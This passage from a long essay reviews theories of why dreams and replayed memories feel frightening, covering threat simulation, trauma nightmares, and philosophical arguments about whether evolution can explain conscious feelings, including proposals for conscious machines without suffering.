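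The philosopher Owen Flanagan argued in a 1995 paper, *Deconstructing Dreams*, that dreams are "the spandrels of sleep", meaning by-products of traits that selection favoured for other reasons. In his view, selection favoured sleep because it restores the body and helps the brain store what it has learned, and favoured conscious thought because it is useful to people who are awake. During sleep, the brain's maintenance work stirs up memories and feelings, and the cortex makes a story out of them, as it does during the day. Flanagan accepted that people can learn about themselves from their dreams, but he thought this use came later.

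In *The Overfitted Brain*, Hoel (2020) argues that dreams reduce overfitting, a function that doesn't depend on fear. A neural network overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Similarly, a rat that has met a predator three times, always at dusk and beside a fallen tree, might learn to fear only that combination and fail to run from the same predator at noon in an open field. Engineers often reduce overfitting by corrupting the training examples, for instance by randomly deleting parts of them, so that the network can't rely on every detail. Dreams leave out detail, mix categories and depart from the day's events, and Hoel argues that this strangeness helps brains in the same way.

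Hoel's evidence includes the finding that long practice at a new game such as Tetris reliably makes people dream about it, although they don't dream of the particular games they played. In another experiment, people who practised a visual task too much became worse at it, and sleep restored their performance. Both results fit his hypothesis, but the second concerns sleep and not specifically dreams, and Hoel raises the same objection to theories of memory storage.

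The comparison with engineering is also incomplete, because nothing outside a dreaming brain labels its scenes. When engineers corrupt a picture of a cat, they still tell the network that it shows a cat. If the rat dreams of a fallen tree without a predator, something in its brain must determine whether the scene counts as dangerous, or the rat may learn to fear trees. An evaluation could do this, but like the −10 in the earlier example, it wouldn't have to hurt.

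| | Threat simulation | By-product of sleep | Overfitted brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most useful kind of dream | A realistic danger and a workable response | None | A strange one, frightening or not |
| What should improve afterwards | Recognising and avoiding danger | Nothing | Applying old lessons to new situations |
| A nightmare that repeats a real event exactly | Possible practice | An accident | Useless, or harmful |

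### How much danger dreams contain

Valli and her colleagues counted as a threat anything in a dream that would endanger a person's body, mind or property if it really happened, including failures and minor mishaps. By this definition, between 66% and 77% of the dreams in three samples of Finnish and Swedish students contained a threat.

One of these groups, 39 Finnish students, also kept a log of daily events for two weeks. Threats appeared in 73% of their dreams but 15% of their log entries. The dream reports were nearly three times as long as the log entries, but they still contained more than twice as many threats per hundred words. About a fifth of the dreamed threats put the dreamer's life at risk, whereas no event in the logs did.

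This is good evidence that people meet more threats in dreams than in waking life. It is weaker evidence that a special system produces the threats in dreams, because the logs recorded what happened to the students and not what they thought about. People often worry about things that never happen, so dreams that continued their waking worries would also contain more threats than their days did.

*Simulation theories of dreaming* contrasts threat simulation with the continuity hypothesis, which holds that dreams reflect waking life but their content has no evolved function. Valli objects that a passive reflection wouldn't favour some kinds of event over others. But waking thought already favours some events, so dreams could inherit that bias. The psychologist G. William Domhoff also describes dreams as simulations, but *Constructive episodic simulation in dreams* notes that his account doesn't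 require them to prepare people for anything.

The measured frequency of threats in dreams also depends on what counts as a threat. In 2004 Susan Malcolm-Smith and Mark Solms asked 401 South African students for their most recent dream and counted only physical threats to the dreamer. According to Valli, 21.2% of the dreams contained one and 8.5% contained a threat to life. The dreamer avoided the danger in 2.7% of all the dreams, or about one in eight of those with a physical threat.

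Valli replies that even these figures imply a lot of practice. She estimates that young adults have about 3.3 dreams a night in REM sleep that they could report if someone woke them, or about 1,200 a year. If 21.2% of those contain a physical threat, a person faces about 255 such threats a year while asleep, far more than most students face while awake. But on the same assumptions, the dreamer avoids only about 33 of them. The estimate also assumes that forgotten dreams are as threatening as remembered ones, although frightening dreams may be easier to remember.

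*Dreaming during the COVID-19 pandemic* distinguishes two skills that dreams might train, recognising a threat quickly and responding to it, so a dreamer who fails to escape the dog may still have practised noticing dogs. But the brain invents the dog's behaviour as well as the dreamer's response, so escaping or being caught in the dream doesn't show what would work against a real dog. In ordinary dreams, though, the students in Valli's samples acted in about half of the threats, and more than nine in ten of those actions would have been reasonable in real life.

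Recurrent dreams are a harder case for the theory, because a rehearsal that is repeated should be a useful one. Zadra, Desjardins and Marcotte (2006), in *Evolutionary function of dreams*, examined 212 recurrent dreams. Valli reports that about two-thirds contained threats and that 65% of those threats were to life, which fits the theory. But 40% of the threats were fictitious, compared with 4% to 8% in the students' ordinary dreams. Running from a monster may still be practice for running from a lion, but counting such dreams as rehearsal makes it harder to test the claim that dreams rehearse realistic dangers.

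### What real danger does to dreams

If real threats activate the system, children living among violence should have more threatening dreams than children living in safety. Valli, Revonsuo and colleagues (2005) tested this in *The threat simulation theory of the evolutionary function of dreaming*, using 763 dreams that 187 children recorded in diaries over a week. Of these children, 64 were Kurdish and severely traumatised, 53 were Kurdish and less traumatised, and 70 were Finnish and had no trauma.

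| Group | Dreams with a threat | Share of words about threats | Average length of a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely traumatised Kurdish children | 79.5% | 61.1% | 55 words |
| Less traumatised Kurdish children | 55.6% | 42.1% | 29 words |
| Finnish children | 31.0% | 20.1% | 25 words |

Longer reports have more room for threats, and the middle group had the most threats per hundred words. But the severely traumatised children also devoted a much larger share of each report to threats, so length doesn't explain the whole pattern. The Finnish children are a poor comparison because they were about three years younger than the others, and younger children tend to have simpler dreams. The two Kurdish groups, however, differed considerably despite being almost the same age. Valli acknowledges that the researchers who coded the dreams mostly knew what the theory predicted.

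A larger study of 356 Palestinian children found a smaller difference. Threats appeared in 58.7% of the dreams of traumatised children and 47.8% of the dreams of the others.

The severely traumatised Kurdish children dreamed of more threats than the Finnish children but responded to no larger a share of them (36%, compared with 40%). Because they had so many more threatening dreams, they still practised a response about twice a week, whereas the Finnish children did so about once a fortnight. The theory predicts more practice, but if the brain produced bad dreams by accident, it would also produce more of them after more bad experiences.

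Malcolm-Smith, Solms and two colleagues found the opposite pattern in 2008. They collected recent dreams from students in Cape Town and Wales. About half of the Cape Town students had experienced a life-threatening event in the previous four years, compared with about a fifth of the students in Wales. Realistic physical threats appeared in 8.65% of the dreams from Cape Town and 18.63% of those from Wales.

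Revonsuo and Valli (2008), in *How to test the threat-simulation theory*, disputed this study, and Valli's thesis lists their objections. Each student contributed only one dream, perhaps remembered days or weeks later. The definition of a threat excluded threats to relatives, property and social standing, though these would also have affected our ancestors' reproductive success. The method also gave unstable results, since the earlier South African sample had reported more than twice as many physical threats. These are reasonable grounds for not treating the result as a refutation. But poor measurement would usually hide a difference between the countries rather than reverse it. The study therefore remains a problem for the claim that real danger reliably produces threatening dreams.

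Threatening dreams can also follow thoughts alone. Feng and Wang (2022), in *Presleep Ruminating on Intrusive Thoughts Increased the Possibility of Dreaming*, randomly assigned 146 people to spend five minutes before sleep either ruminating on an intrusive thought or thinking about anything they liked. Those who ruminated had more threatening dreams and more negative emotions in their dreams. Feng and Wang consider this possible support for threat simulation, but the result supports continuity at least as well, because no new danger had appeared. The woman who dreads the dentist on Sunday evening may dream about dreading him simply because she was thinking about him.

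In 2023 David Samson and colleagues analysed 896 dreams from 234 people. These included BaYaka foragers in the Republic of Congo and Hadza foragers in Tanzania, whose lives are closer to those of our ancestors, as well as several groups in richer countries. They used software to count words related to threats, emotions and social life. The dreams of both forager groups contained a lot of threat, as Revonsuo's theory predicts for people who face real dangers. Yet the Hadza dreams contained little negative emotion, and less than the dreams of people with nightmare disorder.

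Samson and colleagues suggest that healthy dreams connect a threat with a resolution that isn't frightening. Counting words is a crude way to detect fear, especially when people from different cultures describe their dreams in different languages. Still, the Hadza result is a sign that dreams can contain many threats without being full of fear.

### Nightmares after trauma

Some people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) dream repeatedly about the event that caused it, sometimes almost exactly as it happened. Hoel treats these dreams as a pathological exception, since most dreams don't repeat memories. He cites a study of people in an area badly hit by Hurricane Andrew in 1992, in which only those with PTSD dreamed of the hurricane. If exposure to danger were enough to activate threat simulation, the people without PTSD should have dreamed of it too.

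Under Revonsuo's theory, trauma nightmares could be an overactive adaptation. Someone attacked by a neighbouring group was probably at risk of another attack, so our ancestors may have benefited from intense rehearsal. A soldier who has come home to a quiet town no longer needs that rehearsal, but the memory keeps its strong negative charge and the dreaming system keeps selecting it. Some nightmares would then be a side effect of being prepared, like the false alarms that the smoke detector principle permits. This account explains the onset of the nightmares better than it explains why they can repeat the same sequence for years. Someone learning to escape should try different responses, and under Mattar and Daw's rule for choosing replays, a repetition that can't change what the person does has no benefit.

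In a 2007 paper, Tore Nielsen and Ross Levin instead attributed nightmares to a failure of fear extinction, the process by which people or animals become less afraid of something after encountering it without harm. They proposed that an ordinary dream separates the elements of a frightening memory and puts them in new settings. A man who was bitten by a dog might dream that it is in his grandmother's kitchen, doing nothing, and be less afraid of it afterwards. In a nightmare, the fear is too strong for this to work and often wakes the dreamer before anything harmless can follow, so the memory remains as frightening as before.

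Hoel objects that fear is useful, so there is no reason to expect dreams to reduce it. But animals also lose fears while awake once a danger has passed, and a soldier at home has little use for a fear of roadside bombs. A stronger objection is that nobody has shown the new settings in ordinary dreams cause fear to fade.

Nightmares might also be a plain malfunction, rather than a useful function of dreaming that has gone wrong or become excessive. For example, noradrenaline, which normally falls in REM sleep, may stay too high. Prazosin, which blocks some of noradrenaline's effects, reduced nightmares in small trials, but in 2018 Murray Raskind and colleagues found no benefit over a placebo in a trial with 304 veterans. That result counts against a simple excess of noradrenaline as the main cause, though other malfunctions remain possible.

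Treating nightmares lets researchers see what happens when people have fewer of them. In imagery rehearsal therapy, patients write a new version of a nightmare and practise imagining it during the day. In 2001 Barry Krakow and colleagues reported a trial with 168 women who had survived sexual assault and had nightmares and symptoms of PTSD. Those who received the therapy had fewer nightmares, slept better and had milder symptoms than those still waiting for it.

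If the women had needed the nightmares to process their emotions, they should have felt worse without them, but they improved. The trial didn't measure whether they became less careful in dangerous situations, which threat simulation theory would predict. Their improvement also doesn't show whether failed extinction or a malfunction had caused the nightmares, since people should benefit from losing them in either case.

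### Whether frightening dreams make people safer

There is hardly any direct evidence for the central prediction that people who dream of threats avoid real ones better. Valli cites an experiment in which rats deprived of REM sleep spent more time in the open, froze less and were less likely to bury a threatening object, changes that could endanger a wild rat. But depriving rats of REM sleep removes much more than any dreams they may have, and giving them a stimulant to counter the lost sleep didn't show which part of the loss mattered.

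*Dream content and slow waves benefit prey against predator* (Brandão, Scott and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction more directly with a video game. Thirty people played in pairs for 45 minutes. One player, the predator, had a shotgun and tried to kill the other. The prey had no gun and tried to collect medical kits without being killed. Both then had a chance to nap for up to 130 minutes, described any dreams, and played again in the same roles.

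Among the ten prey who had dreamed, those whose dreams related more closely to the game tended to improve their scores more, with a very strong correlation of 0.86. There was no reliable correlation among the six predators who had dreamed, but six people are too few to rule one out.

This result supports rehearsal, but it doesn't clearly support the rehearsal of threats. If dreams rehearse threats, dreams in which the player was prey should have helped most, but the researchers found no reliable link between those dreams and improvement. As a group, players in the prey role improved significantly at collecting medical kits but not at staying alive. No comparison group stayed awake, so thinking about the game during a break might have helped just as much. Brandão and colleagues suggest that dreams rehearse challenges mainly when people feel vulnerable and lack good strategies. That would explain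 the difference between prey and predators, but they formed this idea after seeing the results.

They also didn't ask how frightening the dreams were. Among eight of the prey, those whose heart-rate measurements the researchers associated with less stress tended to improve more. This may be chance with so few people, but it doesn't support the idea that fear produced the improvement. In earlier experiments, people who dreamed about a maze they were learning got better at it, even though the maze posed little threat. Dreaming about a task may therefore be associated with learning it whether or not the task is dangerous.

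In 2020, Virginie Sterpenich and colleagues reported two studies of fear in dreams. In the first, they recorded the brain activity of 18 people and woke them repeatedly during the night. When people reported fear in a dream, the insula and midcingulate cortex, which also respond to threats during the day, had been more active. In the second, 89 people kept dream diaries and then had brain scans while awake. Those who reported fear in more of their dreams had weaker responses to unpleasant stimuli in the insula, midcingulate cortex and amygdala, and more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps to regulate emotion.

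Frightening dreams might have trained these people to stay calm, or people who already regulated their emotions well might have been able to have frightening dreams without waking up or becoming upset. A weaker response to an unpleasant picture also doesn't show that someone is better at avoiding danger, since a person who reacts less to a real threat might be slower to run. The finding therefore fits better with the idea that dreams regulate emotion than with the idea that they train people to escape.

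Moneymaker (2025) gives the feeling a more central role. In *A valuation based theory of learning's origin and development*, he suggests that dreams recall new memories so that emotions can assess their value and the brain can decide which to keep. If so, a dream without emotion would not serve its purpose. But this is a hypothesis, and he offers no experiment that compares emotional and unemotional dreams. He also assumes that animals can assign value to a memory only by feeling it, which experience replay gives some reason to doubt.

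The claim about our ancestors is even further from being tested. Valli estimates that a person would have dreamed of more than 25,000 threats between the ages of 6 and 20. If all this practice increased the number of offspring by just over 1 in 20,000, the advantage would exceed the drift limit for humans, and selection could have favoured it. No experiment with a few dozen people could detect such a small benefit, or a similar loss from broken sleep and tired mornings, so studies that find no effect can't refute the claim. The large number of dreamed threats supports it only if each one has some chance of helping.

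No study has yet separated the benefit of simulating a threat from the benefit of feeling afraid. Brandão and colleagues measured performance but not fear during dreams. Sterpenich and colleagues did measure that fear, but they didn't test avoidance. Researchers could combine the two methods by waking people from dreams, asking what happened and, separately, how frightened they were, and then testing how well they avoid the same danger in a game. They would need many more dreamers and a comparison group that spent the same time awake.

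Even then, people who have calm dreams about predators may differ from people who have terrifying ones. A better experiment might use lucid dreamers, who know they are dreaming and can sometimes control what happens. Researchers could randomly assign them to rehearse the same escape either as a frightening chase or as a game, although knowing that the predator isn't real might reduce the fear. If both groups improved equally, the rehearsal would be useful and the fear would probably be a by-product. If only the frightened dreamers improved, the fear, or the bodily arousal that came with it, would have contributed to the improvement.

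## Whether selection can explain conscious feeling at all

Even if frightened dreamers learned more than calm ones, the difference in their brain states might explain the whole improvement, with the feeling of fear contributing nothing. The same doubt applies to every adaptive explanation of felt replay. Selection can favour a trait only through its effects, so these explanations assume that suffering changes what people and animals do, and that the same signal without suffering would have worked less well.

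### James's argument from pleasure and pain

Some Victorian writers denied that feelings change anything. The philosopher Shadworth Hodgson compared them to the colours of the stones in a mosaic, which do nothing to hold the stones in place. The biologist Thomas Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no influence on the engine. If this view, called epiphenomenalism, is right, the woman with the dentist's appointment feels afraid and rings the surgery because of some process in her brain, and the fear itself has no effect on the call.

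The psychologist William James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that if thoughts and feelings had no effect on the body, someone who knew everything about Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings could explain every mark on the manuscript of *Hamlet* without mentioning his thoughts. James found this hard to believe. He admitted that it is also hard to imagine how the idea of a beefsteak could move a molecule, but he thought it no easier to understand how one molecule moves another.

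James's best evidence that feelings affect behaviour was that things that harm the body mostly hurt, and things the body needs mostly feel good. Andrews and Miller (2025), in *The social origins of consciousness*, quote his example of an animal that enjoys suffocating. If the pleasure makes the animal put its head under water, the animal will live for four or five minutes, and selection will soon eliminate its kind. But if feelings have no effect on behaviour, such an animal will behave like any other, and selection can't eliminate it. Burning could then feel delightful and breathing agonising.

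Drunkenness is an obvious exception, since it is pleasant but harmful. James, borrowing from the physiologist Adolf Fick, answered that if rivers ran with alcohol, people would have evolved either to hate it or to drink it safely.

Felt replay is a different kind of exception. The woman on the sofa is warm, fed and safe, but she suffers. Her feeling fits the drill she is picturing, not her actual situation. Unpleasantness therefore seems to occur when the brain evaluates an event as bad, whether or not the event is happening. James's argument has to explain why this evaluation comes with an unpleasant feeling.

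In *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, Zietsch (2024) estimates how unlikely the match would be by chance. He lists 13 situations, such as touching a hotplate, failing in front of an audience and eating a rich meal, and assumes that each could have felt pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. The chance that all 13 feelings would fit is one in 1,594,323. Zietsch calls this a crude illustration, and the calculation assumes that the 13 feelings are independent. If one rule gave every bad evaluation the same kind of feeling, and another did so for every good evaluation, there would be only nine possible combinations, and the chance of the one people have would be one in nine. That would not be astonishing, though it would leave open why those rules hold and not others.

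### Replies to James

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson answered a simpler objection, that a useless trait could not have evolved. A polar bear's thick coat is heavy, which is a disadvantage, but selection favoured the coat because its warmth mattered more. Jackson thought that feelings, like the coat's weight, might be unavoidable by-products, in their case of brain processes that help an animal survive.

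This shows that feelings could have evolved without having any effect, but it doesn't explain why they match behaviour so well. It's obvious why a thick coat weighs more than a thin one, but nobody yet knows why a process that makes an animal withdraw should feel bad rather than good, or feel like anything at all.

Jackson later gave up epiphenomenalism, partly because it implies that feelings don't cause what people say about them. The study of felt replay relies heavily on such reports. An epiphenomenalist can still trust a report of dread if the same brain process reliably causes both the dread and the report, even though the dread itself doesn't cause the report.

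William Robinson replied to James more directly in a 2007 paper, *Evolution and Epiphenomenalism*. He argued that the match would still need explaining even if feelings did affect behaviour. Suppose unpleasant feelings made animals approach things and pleasant feelings made them withdraw. Selection would then have favoured animals that found food agonising and burns delightful. To explain the actual match, James must also assume that unpleasantness makes animals withdraw. An epiphenomenalist can instead assume that whatever makes an animal withdraw also produces unpleasantness. Each side needs one extra assumption, so the match doesn't clearly favour James.

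In *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* (2014), Joseph Corabi criticised philosophers for treating James's argument as support for any theory in which feelings have effects. Such theories include physicalism, which holds that everything is physical, and interactionism, which holds that feelings are not physical but still act on the brain. Corabi thought this grossly oversimplified the matter, and that the argument failed even after he had repaired it. If he is right, a difficulty for epiphenomenalism is not automatically evidence for any one of its rivals.

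James's defenders can answer that his extra assumption is hardly an assumption, because being repelled seems to be part of feeling something unpleasant. Hedda Hassel Mørch defended a view of this kind in 2017. She imagined a girl, Maya, with a condition that keeps her from feeling pain. After doctors cure it, she steps on a nail and feels pain for the first time. According to Mørch, Maya would know at once, from the feeling alone, that pain will always make her try to avoid it.

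Zietsch doubts this. He argues that a nail through the foot is repulsive anyway, and that nobody who imagines Maya's pain can forget a lifetime of associating pain with injury. He also reports that he often bites the inside of his cheek because he likes the pain, up to the point where he might damage the tissue. But this shows only that people can like the sensation of pain. Mørch could restate her claim as one about unpleasantness, which his cheek-biting doesn't seem to involve. However, "unpleasant" might then just mean "repellent", which would make the claim true by definition.

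Zietsch proposes that sensations start out neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and that people learn which ones are bad. In his view, the brain is born able to detect threats such as injury, and very early in life it learns to treat the sensations that accompany them as bad. He compares pain to a red light that an animal learns to avoid after the light has been paired with electric shocks. As support, he points out that the sharp feeling of a fingernail pressed into the palm is barely unpleasant, but the same feeling would be horrible if it came from inside the eye.

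This could explain the match without any special power in the sensation itself. But newborns cry when a nurse pricks their heels. If Zietsch is right, either they learned in the womb that the sensation is bad, or they cry before it feels bad to them. The theory also suggests that a sensation should become less unpleasant if it keeps recurring without harm, as a fear often does. That fits memories that become less painful over time, but not humiliations that still hurt years later.

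### Theories in which feelings are part of the machinery

Identity theorists hold that a feeling is a brain process, in the way that water is H₂O. If the woman's fear is the process that makes her pick up the telephone, then the fear affects what she does, and selection can act on it. On this view, the epiphenomenalists' problem of how selection could act on a feeling doesn't arise, because the feeling and the useful brain process are the same thing.

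Identity theory lets selection act on feelings, but Zietsch objects that it still doesn't explain why the selected processes feel as they do. If the process that follows a stubbed toe had been identical with the sensation of seeing green, the theory would be equally true and people would protect their toes just as well.

Functionalists go further by defining a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. To them, pain is roughly the state that injury produces and that makes an animal protect itself, learn and look for relief. A state that made people seek out burns would not count as pain, so the match is no longer a coincidence. Zietsch sets this view aside because he defines sensations by how they feel. If functionalists are right, selection can explain pain as completely as it explains digestion. Their critics think a full description of what pain does would still leave out how it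 feels.

### A detector wired straight to avoidance

Suppose two rats escape the same predator and later avoid its den. One stays away because remembering the den frightens it. In the other, the memory triggers avoidance without any feeling. If the two behave alike in every situation, they will leave the same number of offspring on average, and selection will not favour either.

An Open University course text makes this point with a robot called Cog, which a programmer could get to take avoiding action without making its sensor readings feel like anything to it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, quoted in *Phenomenal consciousness*, put it more bluntly, describing consciousness as "among the chronically unemployed".

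*A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain* (Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman, 2021) applies the objection to learning. Researchers often assume that animals do better if they feel and care about the results of their behaviour, because feeling motivates them. But engineers can tie motivation directly to results with a reward function, as Kolodny and colleagues explain in a preprint of the paper, and this leaves feelings with no apparent role. The learner that avoids the bad outcome after A, B and C already works this way.

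People also sometimes behave as if in pain without feeling it. They pull a hand off a hotplate by reflex before they feel pain. In 2020 Hagiwara and colleagues described four patients with epilepsy who grimaced, twisted and screamed during seizures as if in pain but felt none. But a reflex is very simple, and a seizure is not a useful response to anything, so neither shows that a person could plan her week around a dental appointment equally well without feelings.

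The objection also does not rule out an evolutionary explanation. Selection explains why animals have muscles, even though a crane can lift things without them. Similarly, even if an unfelt signal could do what fear does, animals may have evolved to do it through a process that happens to be felt. The objection is strongest against the view that feeling is something extra, added to a process that would work equally well without it.

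### What Hyvärinen's theory leaves out

Hyvärinen accepts much of the objection. In the chapter *Consciousness as the ultimate illusion*, he considers several functions that researchers have proposed for consciousness, including simulating events, choosing actions, communicating with other people and passing information between brain areas. He points out that computers and robots already do such things, and he assumes that present computers feel nothing. He therefore sees little reason to think any of these functions requires feeling.

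Hyvärinen qualifies this with an idea much like the comparison with muscle. Brains are built from different materials than computers, so a computation that is easy for a program might be very difficult for a brain without some conscious mechanism. But he calls this speculation and takes equally seriously the possibility that consciousness only observes mental activity. Many thinkers have called consciousness the tip of an iceberg, with most mental activity below the surface, but he suggests that it may instead be a bird flying over the iceberg.

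He applies this to an evening when he saw a tiger attack a woman in a television series. He kept thinking about the tiger afterwards, with a little fear each time. Replaying the scene might have been useful for learning, but he wondered why his brain could not have done it unconsciously. One answer he considers is that the fear system has to work at every level, and that conscious fear matters because it is broadcast across the brain. That answer is hard to reconcile with his own review, where he was unsure why broadcasting would require conscious experience.

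His other answer is that conscious fear does nothing, but turning it off during replay would be too much trouble. Selection would not remove a feeling that has no effects, so this explains why the feeling would persist once it existed, but not why it arose.

His by-product explanation has the same gap. Its shortcuts might explain why a replayed event sets off the brain's general alarm. But an unfelt alarm would have spread among our ancestors just as well, so selection doesn't explain why this one hurts. Hyvärinen suggests that pain may be so acutely conscious because its broadcasting system is closely related to the one behind consciousness. That would link the alarm to the feeling only if broadcasting makes things conscious, which is the point in question.

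Such a gap doesn't rule out a by-product explanation if something other than selection can fill it. For example, the chemistry of haemoglobin explains why blood is red. Similarly, if broadcasting a bad evaluation always feels bad, Hyvärinen's theory can explain when people suffer. But researchers don't yet have an equivalent explanation of why the broadcast feels bad. They would have to accept the link between broadcast and feeling as a fact about the world, or accept a theory in which the broadcast is the feeling.

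### Attempts to find work for the feeling

*On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (Edelman, 2022) summarises a proposal by Kolodny and colleagues that gives pain a role in controlling behaviour. In their account, several parts of the brain, called actors, compete for control of behaviour. Each actor bids with a limited resource called confidence, which it loses when it bids and regains if it succeeds. The animal feels the loss as pain.

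Suppose one part of the woman's brain favours cancelling her appointment and another favours keeping it, and each starts with 10 units of confidence. The first bids 6, the second bids 5, and she cancels. Her tooth gets worse, so the first part doesn't get its 6 units back. With only 4 left, it can't beat another bid of 5. Parts that exaggerate the benefits of their plans soon run out of confidence, so bids become more accurate.

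A program could hold the same auction with ordinary numbers. Edelman answers that a loss hurts only if it affects the whole system in a way the system can't ignore. Someone playing a computer game can ignore a display of her character's falling health, but if the display were connected to her own vital organs, losing points would hurt. This explains well what makes a warning compelling, and it fits the failure of Brand's gloves. But a computer can't ignore a low battery that shuts it down, and hardly anyone thinks this hurts. The auction also doesn't explain the woman's suffering on Sunday evening, unless her brain charges its actors for failures it has only imagined.

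Léa Moncoucy, Krzysztof Dolega and colleagues propose in *The value of consciousness* (2025) that feelings evolved to signal the approximate adaptive value of things to the animal. For example, an animal eats sugar because it tastes sweet, without knowing how sugar helps it. According to *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, an introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, they think feelings then became goals in themselves, which animals kept pursuing even when doing so worked against survival. This could be relevant to felt replay, since people do many things just to stop a painful thought. But it isn't obvious that a signal of value has to be felt, as the learner with A, B and C again shows.

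Ng's argument that feelings use too many resources to persist without a function does not show that the feelings themselves have one. Selection would keep a brain process that uses many resources only if the process brought some benefit, but if feelings are effects of that process, the benefit could come from its other effects.

In another proposal, feelings help an animal understand its own actions but don't cause them. On this view, the brain predicts the animal's next movement and infers the likely cause, which the animal experiences as pain or hunger. An animal that found itself writhing without feeling pain would waste time working out why.

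However, the explanation can save time only if it affects what the brain does next, which means the feeling does cause something. Selection can't favour an explanation that has no effect. The idea also fits felt replay poorly, because the woman is lying still on a sofa and, apart from her pounding heart, has very little behaviour to explain.

Given these difficulties, some researchers assume that feelings have a function so their research can proceed. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, for example, adopts this assumption as a working hypothesis because it leads to testable predictions. That is a reasonable way to do research, but it gives no independent reason to think the assumption is true.

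### Keeping the motivation without the suffering

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, describes suffering as a new causal force in evolution, because it drives organisms forward. He proposes four conditions for it:

1. The system is conscious.
2. It has a conscious model of itself, so it experiences the state as its own.
3. The state is negative, and the system wants it to end.
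4. The state is "transparent", meaning that the system experiences it as simply real and not as a representation in its brain.

Transparency helps to describe the woman's situation. She knows that the drill is imaginary, but her fear doesn't seem imaginary to her, so knowing that nothing is happening gives her little distance from the fear.

Metzinger also writes that suffering is necessary for a system to motivate itself and become truly intelligent, but he says this in a thought experiment about designing conscious machines and doesn't argue for it there. In a small pilot study, his students received text messages at random moments for a week and decided whether they would want to relive the moment just before each one. They said yes to about 31%. Metzinger speculates that people who noticed how many of their moments were bad might become paralysed, and that evolution therefore gave people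 an overly optimistic story about their lives. This would complicate his claim about motivation, because suffering would motivate people only as long as they didn't notice how much of it there was.

In *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, Agarwal and Edelman (2020) ask whether a conscious machine could keep the benefits of consciousness without suffering. They cite computer simulations in which agents did better with a mixture of positive and negative states than with positive ones alone. The simulated agents presumably felt nothing, so the result is evidence that negative states are useful alongside positive ones, but not that suffering is useful.

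Using Metzinger's conditions, Agarwal and Edelman argue that a machine would lose abilities it needs if it had no self-model or negative states, and would work less efficiently if it constantly saw its experiences as representations. They prefer a machine that identifies with bare awareness, the state that some Buddhist meditators describe, rather than with the self in its self-model. Negative states would still occur and guide its behaviour, but they would not belong to anyone, so it would not suffer.

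This would be close to the off switch that the woman on the sofa needs. But the proposal assumes that a bad state can keep guiding behaviour when nobody identifies with it, an assumption Edelman later doubted.

His main example is breathing, which Agarwal and Edelman had used as a model of a process that runs by itself. People breathe without thinking until something goes wrong. If carbon dioxide builds up in a person's blood, she feels overwhelming panic, because she may have to clear her airway or leave the room at once. The impersonal process becomes personal exactly when she has to act. Edelman also argues that a learner has to assign credit and blame. A learner that treats every mistake as nobody's fault will probably learn badly.

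The panic of suffocation shows that strong feelings accompany some emergencies, but it doesn't show that an unfelt alarm would have failed. Assigning blame doesn't clearly require suffering either. The backward replay from C to A assigns blame to earlier places without involving a self or a feeling. Koizumi's volunteers also learned without reporting any fear, although they were unlearning a danger rather than learning about one.

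Agarwal and Edelman also considered a machine that turns off its self-model during routine work and turns it back on when something dangerous or difficult happens. Such a machine could not suffer while its self-model was off. But if conscious selves mainly help with learning, replay would be a bad time to turn them off, because replay serves learning.

### Pain as a call for help

Barbara Finlay and Supriya Syal suggested in *The pain of altruism* (2014) that human pain evolved partly because people help each other. They proposed that people feel pain and show distress in situations that are not painful for closely related primates, such as apes. Childbirth is an example, and women in labour usually have helpers. Ancestors who were moved to ask for help would have survived more often than those who bore their injuries in silence. *The Landscape of Chronic Pain* also describes how expressing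 pain can arouse empathy and motivate others to help.

A cry for help works because other people hear it, so an unfelt cry might bring the same help. The feeling could matter if it makes the cry harder to fake. If people could scream convincingly at will, they would get help they didn't need, and their companions would eventually stop responding. But to prevent faking, the brain only has to keep screams mostly outside voluntary control. The patients who screamed during seizures without feeling pain show that involuntary screams can occur without it.

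The idea that such feelings evolved as a signal to attract help fits private replay especially poorly. The woman is alone on her sofa, where nobody can see that she is afraid. Her fear might lead her to ring a friend for reassurance, but a brief worry would be enough for that. People also tend to hide the humiliations they replay most often, because telling others could damage their reputations further, and a signal for help should not be strongest when the person wants nobody to know.

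Andrews and Miller propose that feelings first evolved for a social role more than 500 million years ago, when animals began to move quickly and make decisions. This made animals harder for their companions to predict, and groups risked breaking up. Animals that felt bad when they were apart from the group, or out of step with it, paid more attention to each other and stayed together. As evidence of how strong social feelings are, they cite experiments in which animals of many species preferred bodily pain to social pain.

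People often replay rejections and embarrassments, which fits this theory better than Finlay and Syal's. These might hurt so much because losing one's companions was once so dangerous. But a memory of rejection hurts even among friends, so the theory still has to explain why the brain reacts to a remembered separation as if it were a present one. The unfelt-signal objection also applies, because a simple robot can stay near other robots without missing them.

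### What each explanation needs

The explanations of felt replay therefore depend on different assumptions about what feelings are.

| Explanation | Theory of consciousness it needs | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| The feeling guides choices, learning or preparation | One in which feelings have effects, such as identity theory, functionalism or interactionism | Selection favoured the brain process, and the hurt only accompanies it |
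| The feeling comes with circuits that replay shares with real events | Any theory, even epiphenomenalism, that reliably links the broadcast to a bad feeling | The explanation covers the alarm but not the suffering |
| An off switch was too costly, risky or unlikely to evolve | One in which the feeling can be separated from the evaluation, and muting it affects survival or reproduction | No switch is possible, or a switch brings no advantage |
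| The feeling makes people seek help | One in which the feeling itself causes cries and requests | Unfelt cries would bring the same help |
| The brain learns which sensations are bad | One in which sensations affect what the brain learns, which rules out epiphenomenalism | The brain can't learn anything about the sensation |
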